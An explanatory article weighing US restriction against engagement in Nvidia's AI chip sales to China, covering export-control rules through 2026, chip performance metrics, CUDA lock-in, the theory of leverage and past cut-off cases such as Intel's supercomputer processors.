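# Restricting Nvidia's chip sales to China, or keeping Chinese firms on American AI technology: which works better?

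## What are the two policies, and what may Nvidia sell to China today?

Since October 2022 the United States has limited which artificial intelligence (AI) chips American companies may sell to China. The limits mainly affect Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market for these chips. There are two competing policies. Restriction uses export controls to deny Chinese firms advanced AI chips, including the use of such chips in data centres abroad. Engagement means selling Chinese firms some American chips, usually not the newest, so that they keep building on American technology. The US government has tried both, sometimes within the same year, and the rules in force in December 2026 combine them. Nvidia may apply for a licence to sell China a chip two generations old, but it has no realistic prospect of getting a licence for its current chips.

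### The chips and who makes them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to multiply large grids of numbers and add up the results. An AI model consists of such grids. The numbers in them are called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips wired together. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

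Training relies heavily on arithmetic speed and the links between chips, while inference often relies more on memory. The chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each new piece of text, and a fast processor can sit idle while it waits. Designers therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. HBM is the scarcest part in Chinese chip production, and a December 2024 US rule also placed it under export control, as described in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

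Software matters nearly as much as the hardware. Developers program Nvidia's chips through a software layer called CUDA, and engineers have spent well over a decade writing and tuning code for it. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company that is Nvidia's main rival in China, has its own layer, CANN. A firm that switches between them has to rework and retest much of its code. Much of the case for engagement depends on the difficulty of switching.

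Nvidia designs chips but has no factories of its own, so TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures its chips. Huawei also relies on other companies to manufacture the Ascend AI chips it designs, chiefly SMIC, a Chinese company whose factories lag TSMC's. For a good Huawei design to give China many good chips, SMIC has to be able to produce them in volume, and someone has to supply the memory.

### How the export rules measure a chip

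The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and applies the controls. It separates powerful chips from weak ones using a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers in those operations. Multiplying by bit length offsets the speed that chips gain when they work on shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so it gets about the same score either way.

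The H100's score follows from its parts. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, counts 528 matrix-multiplying units on the chip, each performing 1,024 16-bit operations per tick of the clock, at 1.83 billion ticks per second. That makes 989 trillion operations per second, and so:

TPP of the H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H200 pairs the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800. The H20 is a much weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, gives it 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

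TPP of the H20 = 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400 (2,368, to be exact, and the difference turns out to matter)

Some published figures for the same chips are twice as high because they assume that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. The export rules use the lower figure. A November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for certain data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. That is roughly consistent with the lower figure of 15,800 TPP per chip, which gives about 760 chips.

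Different chips can be added together by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one H100. Measured by TPP, an H200 counts as one H100e and an H20 as 0.15, so it takes nearly seven H20s to match an H100.

That conversion is fair for training but undervalues the H20 for inference, because TPP ignores memory. Nvidia cut the H20's computing power but left it a lot of fast memory, and Architects' Tech Alliance's *Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference Chips* calculates that the chip runs large models much better than its computing power suggests. H100e is the best common unit available, but totals in H100e understate what H20s can do for a firm that mainly wants to serve users.

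### From the first controls to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It argued, and restated in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that China wanted advanced chips and supercomputers to build AI models that would help it surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. BIS also said that it did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade, so the rule required a licence only for chips that exceeded set speeds both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China, such as the A800, that were as fast at arithmetic but exchanged data more slowly.

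The rule of October 2023 closed that route. BIS dropped the link-speed test and instead used TPP and performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. As Chiao sets out, the rule also covered chips below that threshold if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. It reviewed applications to sell the most powerful chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that applicants should expect a refusal.

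The H20 falls just outside those limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400. Its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.9, just under 3.2. Nvidia could therefore sell it to China without a licence, and did so until April 2025, when the Trump administration told the company it would need one. GuruFocus' *Nvidia Faces $5.5 Billion Hit as Huang Flags Huawei AI Challenge* (2025) reported that Nvidia faced a loss of $5.5 billion.

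The administration reversed course within months. In August 2025 President Trump said Nvidia and its American competitor AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China in return for export approvals. On 4 December six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have barred the government for at least 30 months from licensing any chip more powerful than those already permitted. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China despite objections* (2025) covers the deal and the reaction in Congress.

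Four days later, however, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. The H200 has a TPP of 15,800, more than six times the H20's 2,400.

### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new one to qualify. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that the rule names, is close to the bandwidth limit. AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* lists 48 terabytes per second for a set of eight,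 or 6,000 gigabytes per second each.

For chips that qualify, the terms are these:

- BIS reviews each application case by case. It may still refuse, but it no longer starts from a presumption of denial.
- The computing power that a company exports to China and Macau in a given chip may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped of that chip to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s at home, it could send 500,000 to China. The count runs from the chip's first US sale, so the allowance grows with every further sale there.
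- The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay any American customer's order, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before it leaves, though it may test a sample of the batch.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must tell BIS how. Military and intelligence users may not have the chips or rent time on them, and the exporter has to list the remote users it knows of from China and seven other places.
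- A 25% tariff applies when the chips enter the United States.

The last item is a tariff on imports, even though the policy concerns exports. The law firm Covington (2026) explains how it applies to chips bound for China. TSMC makes the chips abroad, the testing condition brings them to the United States first, and the tariff, which Trump proclaimed on 14 January, is presumably due when they arrive. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share when the chips enter the country. Chips for American data centres, research and start-ups are exempt, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so in practice the tariff applies to chips that are passing through.

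The relaxed policy on H200s covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese firm that wants the chip for its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial, as does a trader who wants to ship H200s to China from a third country. Some of the conditions will be hard to enforce, because BIS would have to find out who is renting time on machines inside Chinese data centres.

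### The position in December 2026

On paper, Nvidia may sell the H20 and the H200 to China under licence, and Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reports that all its other processors remain under embargo. Nvidia asked to sell its next-generation Blackwell chips, but the administration never gave permission. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the government had approved H200 licences for selected Chinese customers.

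In practice Nvidia sells neither chip to China. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, but Beijing had been restricting the purchases, and on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule that took effect two days later and requires licences for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

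The politics have also changed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the most prominent advocate of selling to China, resigned on 12 November after reports of affairs, one of them with a Chinese executive who US officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for it. Huang told two House committees on 1 December that he did not believe the executive was a spy and that Nvidia obeys the export laws, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Several bills before Congress would tighten the controls. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block chip licences much as it can block arms sales, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. These events don't settle whether Huang's argument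 is right, and some people with no connection to Nvidia also defend it.

### The two positions

Supporters of engagement argue that if Chinese firms cannot buy AI chips from Nvidia, they will buy them from Huawei, which would then have a home market without American competition. The revenue would pay for better chips, and users would help improve Huawei's software. In time Huawei would sell abroad, and other countries would build on Chinese standards. Huang compares this with 5G mobile networks, where in his view the United States mistakenly let China take the lead. If Nvidia sells instead, the argument goes, Chinese developers will keep writing for CUDA, the revenue will fund American research, and Washington will have a supply of chips it could later withhold. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a similar reason for the January rule in the bureau's *Department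 of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". Nvidia would also earn a great deal from this policy. Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

Supporters of restriction argue that China cannot yet make enough good chips to meet its own demand, so every chip an American company sells there adds to what Chinese developers can train and run. This matters because computing power ("compute") is a main ingredient of advanced AI, both military and commercial. They also argue that sales won't keep China dependent on American chips, because Beijing intends to replace them whatever Washington does. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that China will need many years to build its own chip industry and that selling it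 chips gives it "a big boost during that time", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has an interest of its own, but the position has many other supporters. Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, told a House committee the same month that denying adversaries advanced compute is a matter of national security, and then said he had copied that sentence from the Trump administration.

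These positions are closer than the rhetoric suggests, since both accept a limit on sales. IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* quotes Huang's remarks to the House committees: "Access to advanced technology carries risks, and national security must set the boundaries." His statement to the Senate two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), added that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Nvidia said on 30 November that it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. The SAFE Chips Act, which favoured restriction, would have left the chips already permitted on the market. Few people in the debate want to sell China every kind of chip or none at all. They disagree about where to set the limit and, less openly, about its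 purpose.

### Four meanings of "works better"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from that second disagreement. A policy can work better in at least four senses:

- Less Chinese AI capability. Chinese firms train weaker models than they otherwise would, train them later, or can serve fewer users with them.
- A weaker Chinese chip industry. Huawei, SMIC and their suppliers produce fewer or worse chips, or earn less to invest in the next ones.
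- More US leverage. Washington can get Beijing or Chinese firms to do something, or refrain from it, because they depend on a supply that it can cut off.
- A stronger US position elsewhere. American companies earn more, spend more on research and hold more of the market in the rest of the world.

One policy need not be better on all four. Suppose that a Chinese internet company buys 100,000 H200s. It gains 100,000 H100e of compute as soon as it switches them on, which counts against engagement on capability. If it would otherwise have bought Huawei chips, Huawei loses the order, which counts in favour of engagement on the chip industry. But if Huawei was already selling everything that SMIC could make, it sells those chips to the next customer and loses no sales. Washington gains leverage if the company would be in trouble without a second shipment and Washington would actually refuse one.

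The export controls on chip-making machines are a separate policy. They limit what SMIC can manufacture, regardless of what Nvidia may sell, so a person can consistently support them while wanting Nvidia to sell H200s in China. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, was referring to those machines when he told senators in June 2026 that export controls were crucial to the American lead.

The four measures also matter over different periods. Compute matters immediately, while market share and technical standards build up over a decade or more, as they did in 5G. People who agree on every fact about chips can therefore still want different policies. Those who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive will care most about capability and may accept a stronger Huawei in 2035, while those who expect a long industrial contest will care more about market share and standards.

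## How would selling chips give Washington influence over Chinese AI?

Supporters of engagement often argue for getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the phrase in July 2025, when the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20, as Rabello (2025) reported in *Lutnick*. Louis-Vincent Gave, who heads the financial firm Gavekal, compared the approach to a drug dealer's. Nvidia wants to "hook" China, he said in remarks quoted by The Korea Times, "and then once they're hooked up, we have power over them".

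To get from a sale to power over the buyer, the argument needs four premises:

1. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software layer.
2. Huawei loses the money that they spend on Nvidia chips.
3. Their dependence on American chips gives the United States influence over them, or over Beijing.
4. That influence is worth more than the computing power that China gets with the chips.

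Supporters rely on different premises. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, stressed Huawei's losses. In an interview reported in Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025), he said the United States was not selling China its latest chips, "but we can deprive Huawei". Lutnick stressed dependence, and Quartz quotes him as saying that China is "more than capable of building their own" chips and that Washington should stay slightly ahead of Chinese chipmakers "so they keep buying our chips". Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security said the January 2026 rule would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, which is closest to the premise about CUDA.

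Jensen Huang made the fullest version of the case in *‘I take full responsibility’*, his prepared statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026. He wrote that restrictions can give Huawei "a protected home market", and that global reliance on American technology can strengthen Washington's "ability to shape who can access the most advanced technology". In his statement to the Senate two days later, he still said that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology, but he left out Huawei, 5G and the point about access.

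The argument that selling chips would give Washington influence over Chinese AI depends on all four premises, but the argument that sales would weaken Huawei doesn't need the one about influence.

### What holds a developer to CUDA

Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code themselves. They describe a model in the programming language Python, using a free toolkit such as PyTorch, which passes each step to a ready-made routine. On Nvidia chips, many of those routines come from libraries that Nvidia tunes for each chip generation, including one for multiplying grids of numbers, one for other common operations, and one for moving data between chips. When no ready-made routine is fast enough, the developer's engineers write one, called a kernel, that fits the calculation to the chip's memory and processing units. A leading AI company accumulates many kernels.

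Moving a model to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, then involves roughly this work:

- Engineers install Huawei's adapter for PyTorch, which sends the standard operations to CANN's libraries. Ordinary code often runs after modest changes.
- They rewrite the custom kernels. Ascend chips arrange their memory and processing units differently, so a good kernel usually needs a new design, and a line-by-line translation would run slowly.
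- They divide the model among the chips again, because an Ascend cluster has different links between chips and different amounts of memory on each.
- They check that the new version computes the same thing. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently, and small errors can build up over weeks of training.
- They find out why it is slow, or why it crashed. The fault may lie in the model, the new kernels, CANN itself or a failing chip.

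Experience matters most for the last item. An engineer with a CUDA problem can usually find someone who has already solved it, and companies can hire people who have used CUDA since university. CANN has fewer users, so engineers have fewer existing solutions to draw on. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Jordan Schneider in the August 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY POD* that Ascend chips also overheat and that buyers could not get enough of them.

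Switching away from Nvidia is much harder for training than for inference. Inference only requires running a finished model forwards, with no month-long job to keep stable, and one team's port of a popular open model can serve every company that uses it. This weakens the case for engagement, because the H20, the chip Washington was most comfortable selling, is mainly for inference, the work that firms can move most easily. The H200 is also good for training, so developers who use it should find it harder to switch, but it gives China far more compute.

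Heim argues that even the harder kind of move takes a one-time effort. Google moved to chips of its own design, and Anthropic has been shifting work to Google's and Amazon's chips. That slightly understates the work, since a company that uses both Nvidia and Huawei chips has to maintain two versions of its code for every new model. But the second port takes less work than the first, because the team and tools already exist.

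So the premise that buyers of Nvidia chips stay on CUDA is partly right. They will do most of their work on it while Nvidia's chips are better, but they may also learn CANN. On the same podcast, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, raised the possibility that Chinese internet companies buy Ascends to please the government and leave them unused. Heim thought instead that the big Chinese cloud companies were all buying some Ascends as a hedge, because American policy kept changing and they did not know when Washington would cut them off.

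### Taking customers from Huawei

A sale by Nvidia takes revenue from Huawei only if Huawei had a chip to sell instead. In June 2025 Kessler told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, as Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Heim compared that with projections that Nvidia would sell China a million H20s, five times as many. On those numbers, most H20s would have gone to customers Huawei could not have supplied. Huawei's output changes, though, so this may not hold in later years.

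The claim that Nvidia's sales take business from Huawei is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they give Washington influence. The more of China's demand Huawei can meet, the more business Nvidia's sales take from it, but the less a cut-off would hurt Chinese firms, because they could buy from Huawei instead. A supporter of engagement can reconcile the two claims by arguing that Huawei is short of chips now, and that sales in the meantime keep developers on Nvidia's CUDA software, so Huawei will have fewer willing customers when its factories catch up. That is coherent, but it depends almost entirely on software habits lasting for years.

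Huang's own statements have the same problem. In May 2026 he told Fox Business that China did not need Nvidia's chips because it "obviously has all the chips they need". If that is literally true, selling China more chips would do little harm, which supports his case. But China would also have little to fear from losing Nvidia's chips.

### Four things called influence

People in this debate use "influence" to mean at least four things: a large market share, the power to set technical standards, the ability to threaten to cut off supply, and knowledge of what customers are doing. Chip sales would provide some of these much better than others.

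Market share is the easiest gain from selling chips, since selling more in China gives Nvidia more of that market and more money for research. Sacks measures success by market share, and says America has won if its technology has, say, 80% of the world market in five years. But market share alone doesn't let Washington make anyone do anything. As Heim pointed out, running on CUDA doesn't make a Chinese model more aligned with American values, and the buyer of a chip can use it for whatever it likes.

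In mobile networks, a standard is a published specification that every manufacturer follows, and companies with patents on it collect royalties. CUDA is a private Nvidia product that became a standard because so many developers write software for it. Huang worries that Chinese developers will stop. Several of them, including DeepSeek, publish their models for anyone to download, and a model tuned for Nvidia chips gives people worldwide a reason to buy those chips. *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026), a summary of part of an interview, reports that Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's next release ran best on Huawei hardware first. Sales to China plausibly help keep developers on CUDA, but the benefit goes first to Nvidia. Washington gains influence only through its power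 to tell Nvidia whom it may supply, and using that power would mean blocking sales to someone, which is itself a restriction.

The other two meanings draw on a theory of how a state can exploit its position in a global economic network, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). As the encyclopedia article *Weaponized interdependence* summarises it, a state with authority over a central hub can gather information from what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or deny others access to it (the chokepoint effect). *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article about Cold War export controls, describes a view that extends this reasoning to semiconductors by treating Chinese dependence on imported chip technology as a potent weapon for Washington.

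Farrell applies the idea more narrowly than many others who use it. In an interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT, he reserved it for cases where a great power controls something "that you simply cannot get anywhere else very easily". The most advanced chip-making machines meet that condition, since one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. AI chips meet it only partly, because Chinese firms can buy Ascend chips instead. Those chips are worse and have been scarce, though more factories can relieve the shortage.

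A chip cutoff would also take effect slowly. A bank that loses access to the dollar payment system is hurt the same day, but a company that loses access to Nvidia keeps the chips it already has. If it normally replaces a fifth of its chips each year, it still has about 80% of them a year later. Because the damage comes from failing to grow while competitors do, the company has time to find other suppliers.

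Renting computing power to Chinese firms would give Washington much more control than selling them chips. Heim suggested that if Washington wanted Chinese firms to have American compute, American cloud companies should rent it to them, because rented access can be ended. A cloud company can close an account within minutes. It can also see who the customer is and how much computing they do, which is the simplest form of the panopticon effect. Such rentals were legal when Heim said this, but the rule of November 2026 restricted large ones.

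Sales reveal much less. The January 2026 rule asks exporters to list the remote users they know of, but exporters depend on what Chinese buyers tell them. Nvidia has had trouble tracking its chips even outside China. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that Huang told the Senate smuggled computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China through "our customers' customers' customers". Two days earlier, he had told House members that he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based former customer that US officials suspect of diverting them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

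Chip sales can also make Nvidia dependent on China. Miller suggested that Beijing might pressure Nvidia to lobby Washington on China's behalf, as Beijing has done with other American technology companies. Such pressure works better when Nvidia earns more in China.

### Why a threat wears out

Of the four, a threatened cut-off comes closest to what most people mean by power over China. Its weakness is that the target can prepare. Suppose a Chinese internet company would lose $2 billion if Washington stopped its supply of Nvidia chips, and that it could move to Huawei beforehand for $300 million. Moving is worthwhile if the expected loss from staying is larger than the cost of moving:

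probability of a cut-off × $2 billion > $300 million

probability of a cut-off > 300 / 2,000 = 15%

So the company should stay with Nvidia if it estimates the risk at 10% and leave if it estimates it at 20%. This assumes that it cares only about average outcomes, that moving early avoids the whole loss, and that Huawei has equally good chips to sell. The case for engagement is much stronger if the last assumption is false. If Huawei's slower Ascend chips would cost the company another $500 million, the threshold for leaving rises to 800 / 2,000, or 40%. If Huawei has no chips to spare, the company cannot leave.

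Selling more chips can also work against engagement. Suppose the company doubles its use of Nvidia chips, so that a cut-off would cost it $4 billion. The cost of moving might stay near $300 million, because most of the porting work is engineering that the company does once, however many chips it has. Moving then becomes worthwhile at a lower risk of a cut-off, 7.5%, even though the cut-off itself would do more damage. The difficulty of switching keeps a customer in place, and selling more chips adds less to that difficulty than to the potential loss.

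The company also has a cheaper option than leaving Nvidia. It can keep a working version of its software on a few thousand Ascend chips for perhaps $40 million, which would reduce the loss from a cut-off by $800 million. That is worth the money if the chance of a cut-off is above 5%. This fits Heim's description of companies that prefer Nvidia but buy some Ascends anyway.

Washington's threat to cut off chips works only if Chinese companies believe it, but a company that believes it will raise its estimate of the risk of a cut-off. If that estimate goes from 5% to 30%, the company in the original example starts moving to Huawei, and once it has moved, Washington can no longer threaten it. If Washington never makes a threat, the dependence may last, but Washington gets nothing in return. A cut-off without warning would do the most damage, but it would work only once because every other Chinese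 company would see it.

Beijing, which is usually the party Washington wants to influence, has more reason to prepare for a cutoff than any single company, because it bears every company's losses. It can also subsidise the move away from American technology. Chinese analysts have known Farrell and Newman's theory for years. ChinAI's *Weaponized Interdependence in Chinese cyberstrategy discussions* describes an essay by Xu Xiujun of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The essay, written in 2021 after Washington had cut off Huawei, essentially restates the theory, including both mechanisms.

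Huang made much the same point in July 2025, when he said there was no need to worry about the Chinese military using Nvidia chips because "they simply can't rely on it" and the supply could be "limited at any time". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* quotes the exchange. If he is right, the same risk gives any bank, telecoms company or AI developer that Beijing considers important a reason to avoid American chips too.

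China's dependence on American chips might shape Beijing's behaviour if Washington kept quiet about it, as reliance on the dollar sometimes does. Chinese companies that heard no threats would also see less risk of being cut off. But American officials have not kept quiet. The administration barred sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and allowed them again within months, and then the commerce secretary talked on television about addiction to American technology. Chinese leaders found the remark "insulting", according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, which cites the Financial Times.

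Washington can also use chips as leverage without Chinese dependence on them, by withholding them and offering to sell some in exchange for a concession. Schneider thought Washington could have traded the H20 for something from Beijing, such as restraint towards the Philippines, and Heim said he would accept H20 sales as part of a good enough security deal. Instead, the government got a promise that American companies would pay it 15% of the revenue.

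### Will China build its own chips anyway?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejects the idea that sales would make China dependent on American chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that the Chinese cannot be made "addicted" because they are "determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another". In a footnote, he says that restriction can deny them chips for a few years at most, after which they will build their own. He thinks the most powerful AI will very likely arrive in those years, which he believes makes the sales worse, but he writes that he would oppose them even if it were much further off.

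Some supporters of engagement also came to doubt the plan. In December 2025, four days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, Sacks said, "They're rejecting our chips." Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports that he was relying on a news article and that he thought China was refusing the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence.

*Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026), a summary of another part of the Patel interview, reports Huang's reply that people who expect China to stop relying on American technology regardless have "a losing mindset". A better argument for his position is that Beijing can order a company to buy Huawei's Ascend chips, but good software comes from thousands of developers using it, complaining and fixing things. Heim, who opposes the sales, agreed that Huawei's software is worse the fewer people use it, and that selling American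 chips may delay Chinese ones to some degree. On this view, selling chips could succeed even if China never became dependent in any lasting way, as long as it slowed Huawei enough to justify the computing power China gained.

Critics answer that foreign products have sold well in China without locking the country in. Patel raised the examples of Teslas and iPhones with Huang. Heim cited Volkswagen, which sold cars there very profitably for decades without stopping BYD, its Chinese competitor. These cases show that a good foreign product can coexist with a fast-growing domestic industry, but they are weaker evidence about CUDA, because leaving CUDA means rewriting code and switching car brands involves no similar work. Heim's stronger argument is that SMIC would keep improving even if nobody in China bought Huawei's Ascend chips, because phone chips usually come first on the most advanced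 production lines and AI chips benefit later. If so, Nvidia's sales would slow progress in Huawei's software more than in China's chip factories.

On the evidence so far, Amodei is probably right that the United States cannot count on China's dependence as a lasting source of power. His argument is weaker if he means that American sales don't affect how quickly Huawei catches up.

### The price of influence, and who profits

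Both men have money at stake, which doesn't make either argument wrong but means that neither man is a neutral judge of what compute is worth. Huang's company would be the main seller in a market that he values at $50 billion. At the Senate hearing, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, put Nvidia's profit margin on its chips at 75%. Anthropic sells AI models, and Chinese developers are weaker competitors when they have less compute. Miller said that selling chips to China is good for American chip companies and bad for American AI companies. Anthropic also depends on Nvidia less than some of its rivals do. Heim said, based on conversations with people at AI companies, that others keep quiet partly because they fear offending their supplier. But Nvidia has also invested $10 billion in Anthropic, according to *Jensen Huang*, another summary of the Patel interview.

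The two sides disagree most about how dangerous the compute is. Amodei compares selling chips to China with selling North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the casings. Huang called comparing AI to enriched uranium "lunacy". Amodei's analogy assumes that the compute is extremely dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Heim's analysis is more useful. Chips improve so quickly that an H20 sold in 2025 will hardly matter by 2030. If AI is not decisive before then, selling H20s does the United States little harm and earns some money. If it is, China gets the extra compute when it matters most. Heim was unsure which is right, and opposed the sales to limit the damage in the worse case.

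Washington can try to gain more influence while selling less compute. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed to Lutnick that American companies sell only chips slightly better than the best China can make in quantity, and that Washington hold China's total computing power to 10% of America's. The committee wanted to extend Chinese dependence while limiting Chinese AI. These aims conflict, because a chip that is only slightly better gives a Chinese company little reason to risk being cut off, while a much better chip gives China much more compute.

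The small number of chips sold also limits Washington's influence. In July 2026 Kessler told a House committee that there had been "very few shipments" of H200s to China, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from a think tank that regards the sales as a serious risk. That should reassure people worried about China's computing power, but a few shipments cannot make an industry dependent on American chips. Since Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November, Washington has had no legal supply to withhold.

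## Has dependence on American technology given Washington leverage before?

The third premise of the case for engagement is that dependence on American technology gives Washington influence over Chinese firms or over Beijing. Washington has cut off Chinese buyers several times since 2015, and those cases can be used to test the premise. A cut-off that weakens the target without changing its behaviour may still be worthwhile, but it would support the case for restriction, not engagement.

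| Case | What the Chinese side depended on | What Washington did | What Washington obtained | Time to a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, 2015 | Intel processors | Refused a licence, then listed four institutions | A delay of roughly two years to one machine | About two and a half years for one of two Intel parts |
| ZTE, 2018 | American components, phone chips and Android | Banned American sales to the company for three months | $1.4 billion, a new board and ten years of monitoring | No substitute before the ban ended |
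| Huawei phones, 2019–2020 | Google's apps, and chips from TSMC | Cut off both, with no end date | A much weaker Huawei phone business abroad, but no settlement | Two to five years for the operating system, three for the processor |
| Chip-design software, 2025 | Programs from three Western suppliers | Required licences for about five weeks | A Chinese pledge to approve rare-earth exports | No substitute before the ban ended |
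| Jet engines, 2025 | GE engines for two Chinese airliners | Suspended licences for about five weeks | Part of the same bargain over rare earths | None by 2026 for the smaller airliner |

### Intel and the supercomputers

In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship processors for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied and the department refused. In February 2015 the department put China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. It did so because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the university had used American parts to build two supercomputers that US officials believed were used for nuclear weapons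 work.

In June 2016, a year after America refused to sell China the chips, the Sunway TaihuLight became the world's fastest computer, using China's own processors. It ran at 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations per second), nearly three times as fast as the previous leader, Tianhe-2. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, judged that the ban probably had no effect on the machine's timing, although people often tell the story as if it did, because its builders were already expecting the new Chinese processor. They had put an earlier version into a smaller machine in 2011.

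The ban did stop the university from upgrading Tianhe-2 with newer Intel coprocessors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The university developed its own instead, the Matrix-2000. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, put its peak at about 2.5 trillion operations per second, against 1 trillion for the old Intel coprocessor. The Intel coprocessor that Washington had blocked reached about 3 trillion. The machine kept its Intel main processors. Feldman had expected the Intel upgrade to bring Tianhe-2 to around 100 petaflops well before June 2016. The Chinese version's theoretical peak came close to that, but only in late 2017 or 2018, so the ban delayed the upgrade by roughly two years. According to WikiChip, the university was planning the Matrix-2000 before the ban, so the chip was not purely a response to it.

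After Washington cut off a few Chinese institutions, the others kept buying American chips. The June 2018 list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers included 206 in China, and 476 of the 500 used Intel processors (TOP500, 2018). Even if all 24 machines without Intel processors were in China, at least 182 Chinese machines had Intel processors. This supports the first premise of engagement, that buyers who can get American chips will stay with them. It is not evidence of leverage, because Washington did not ask for anything in return for the chips.

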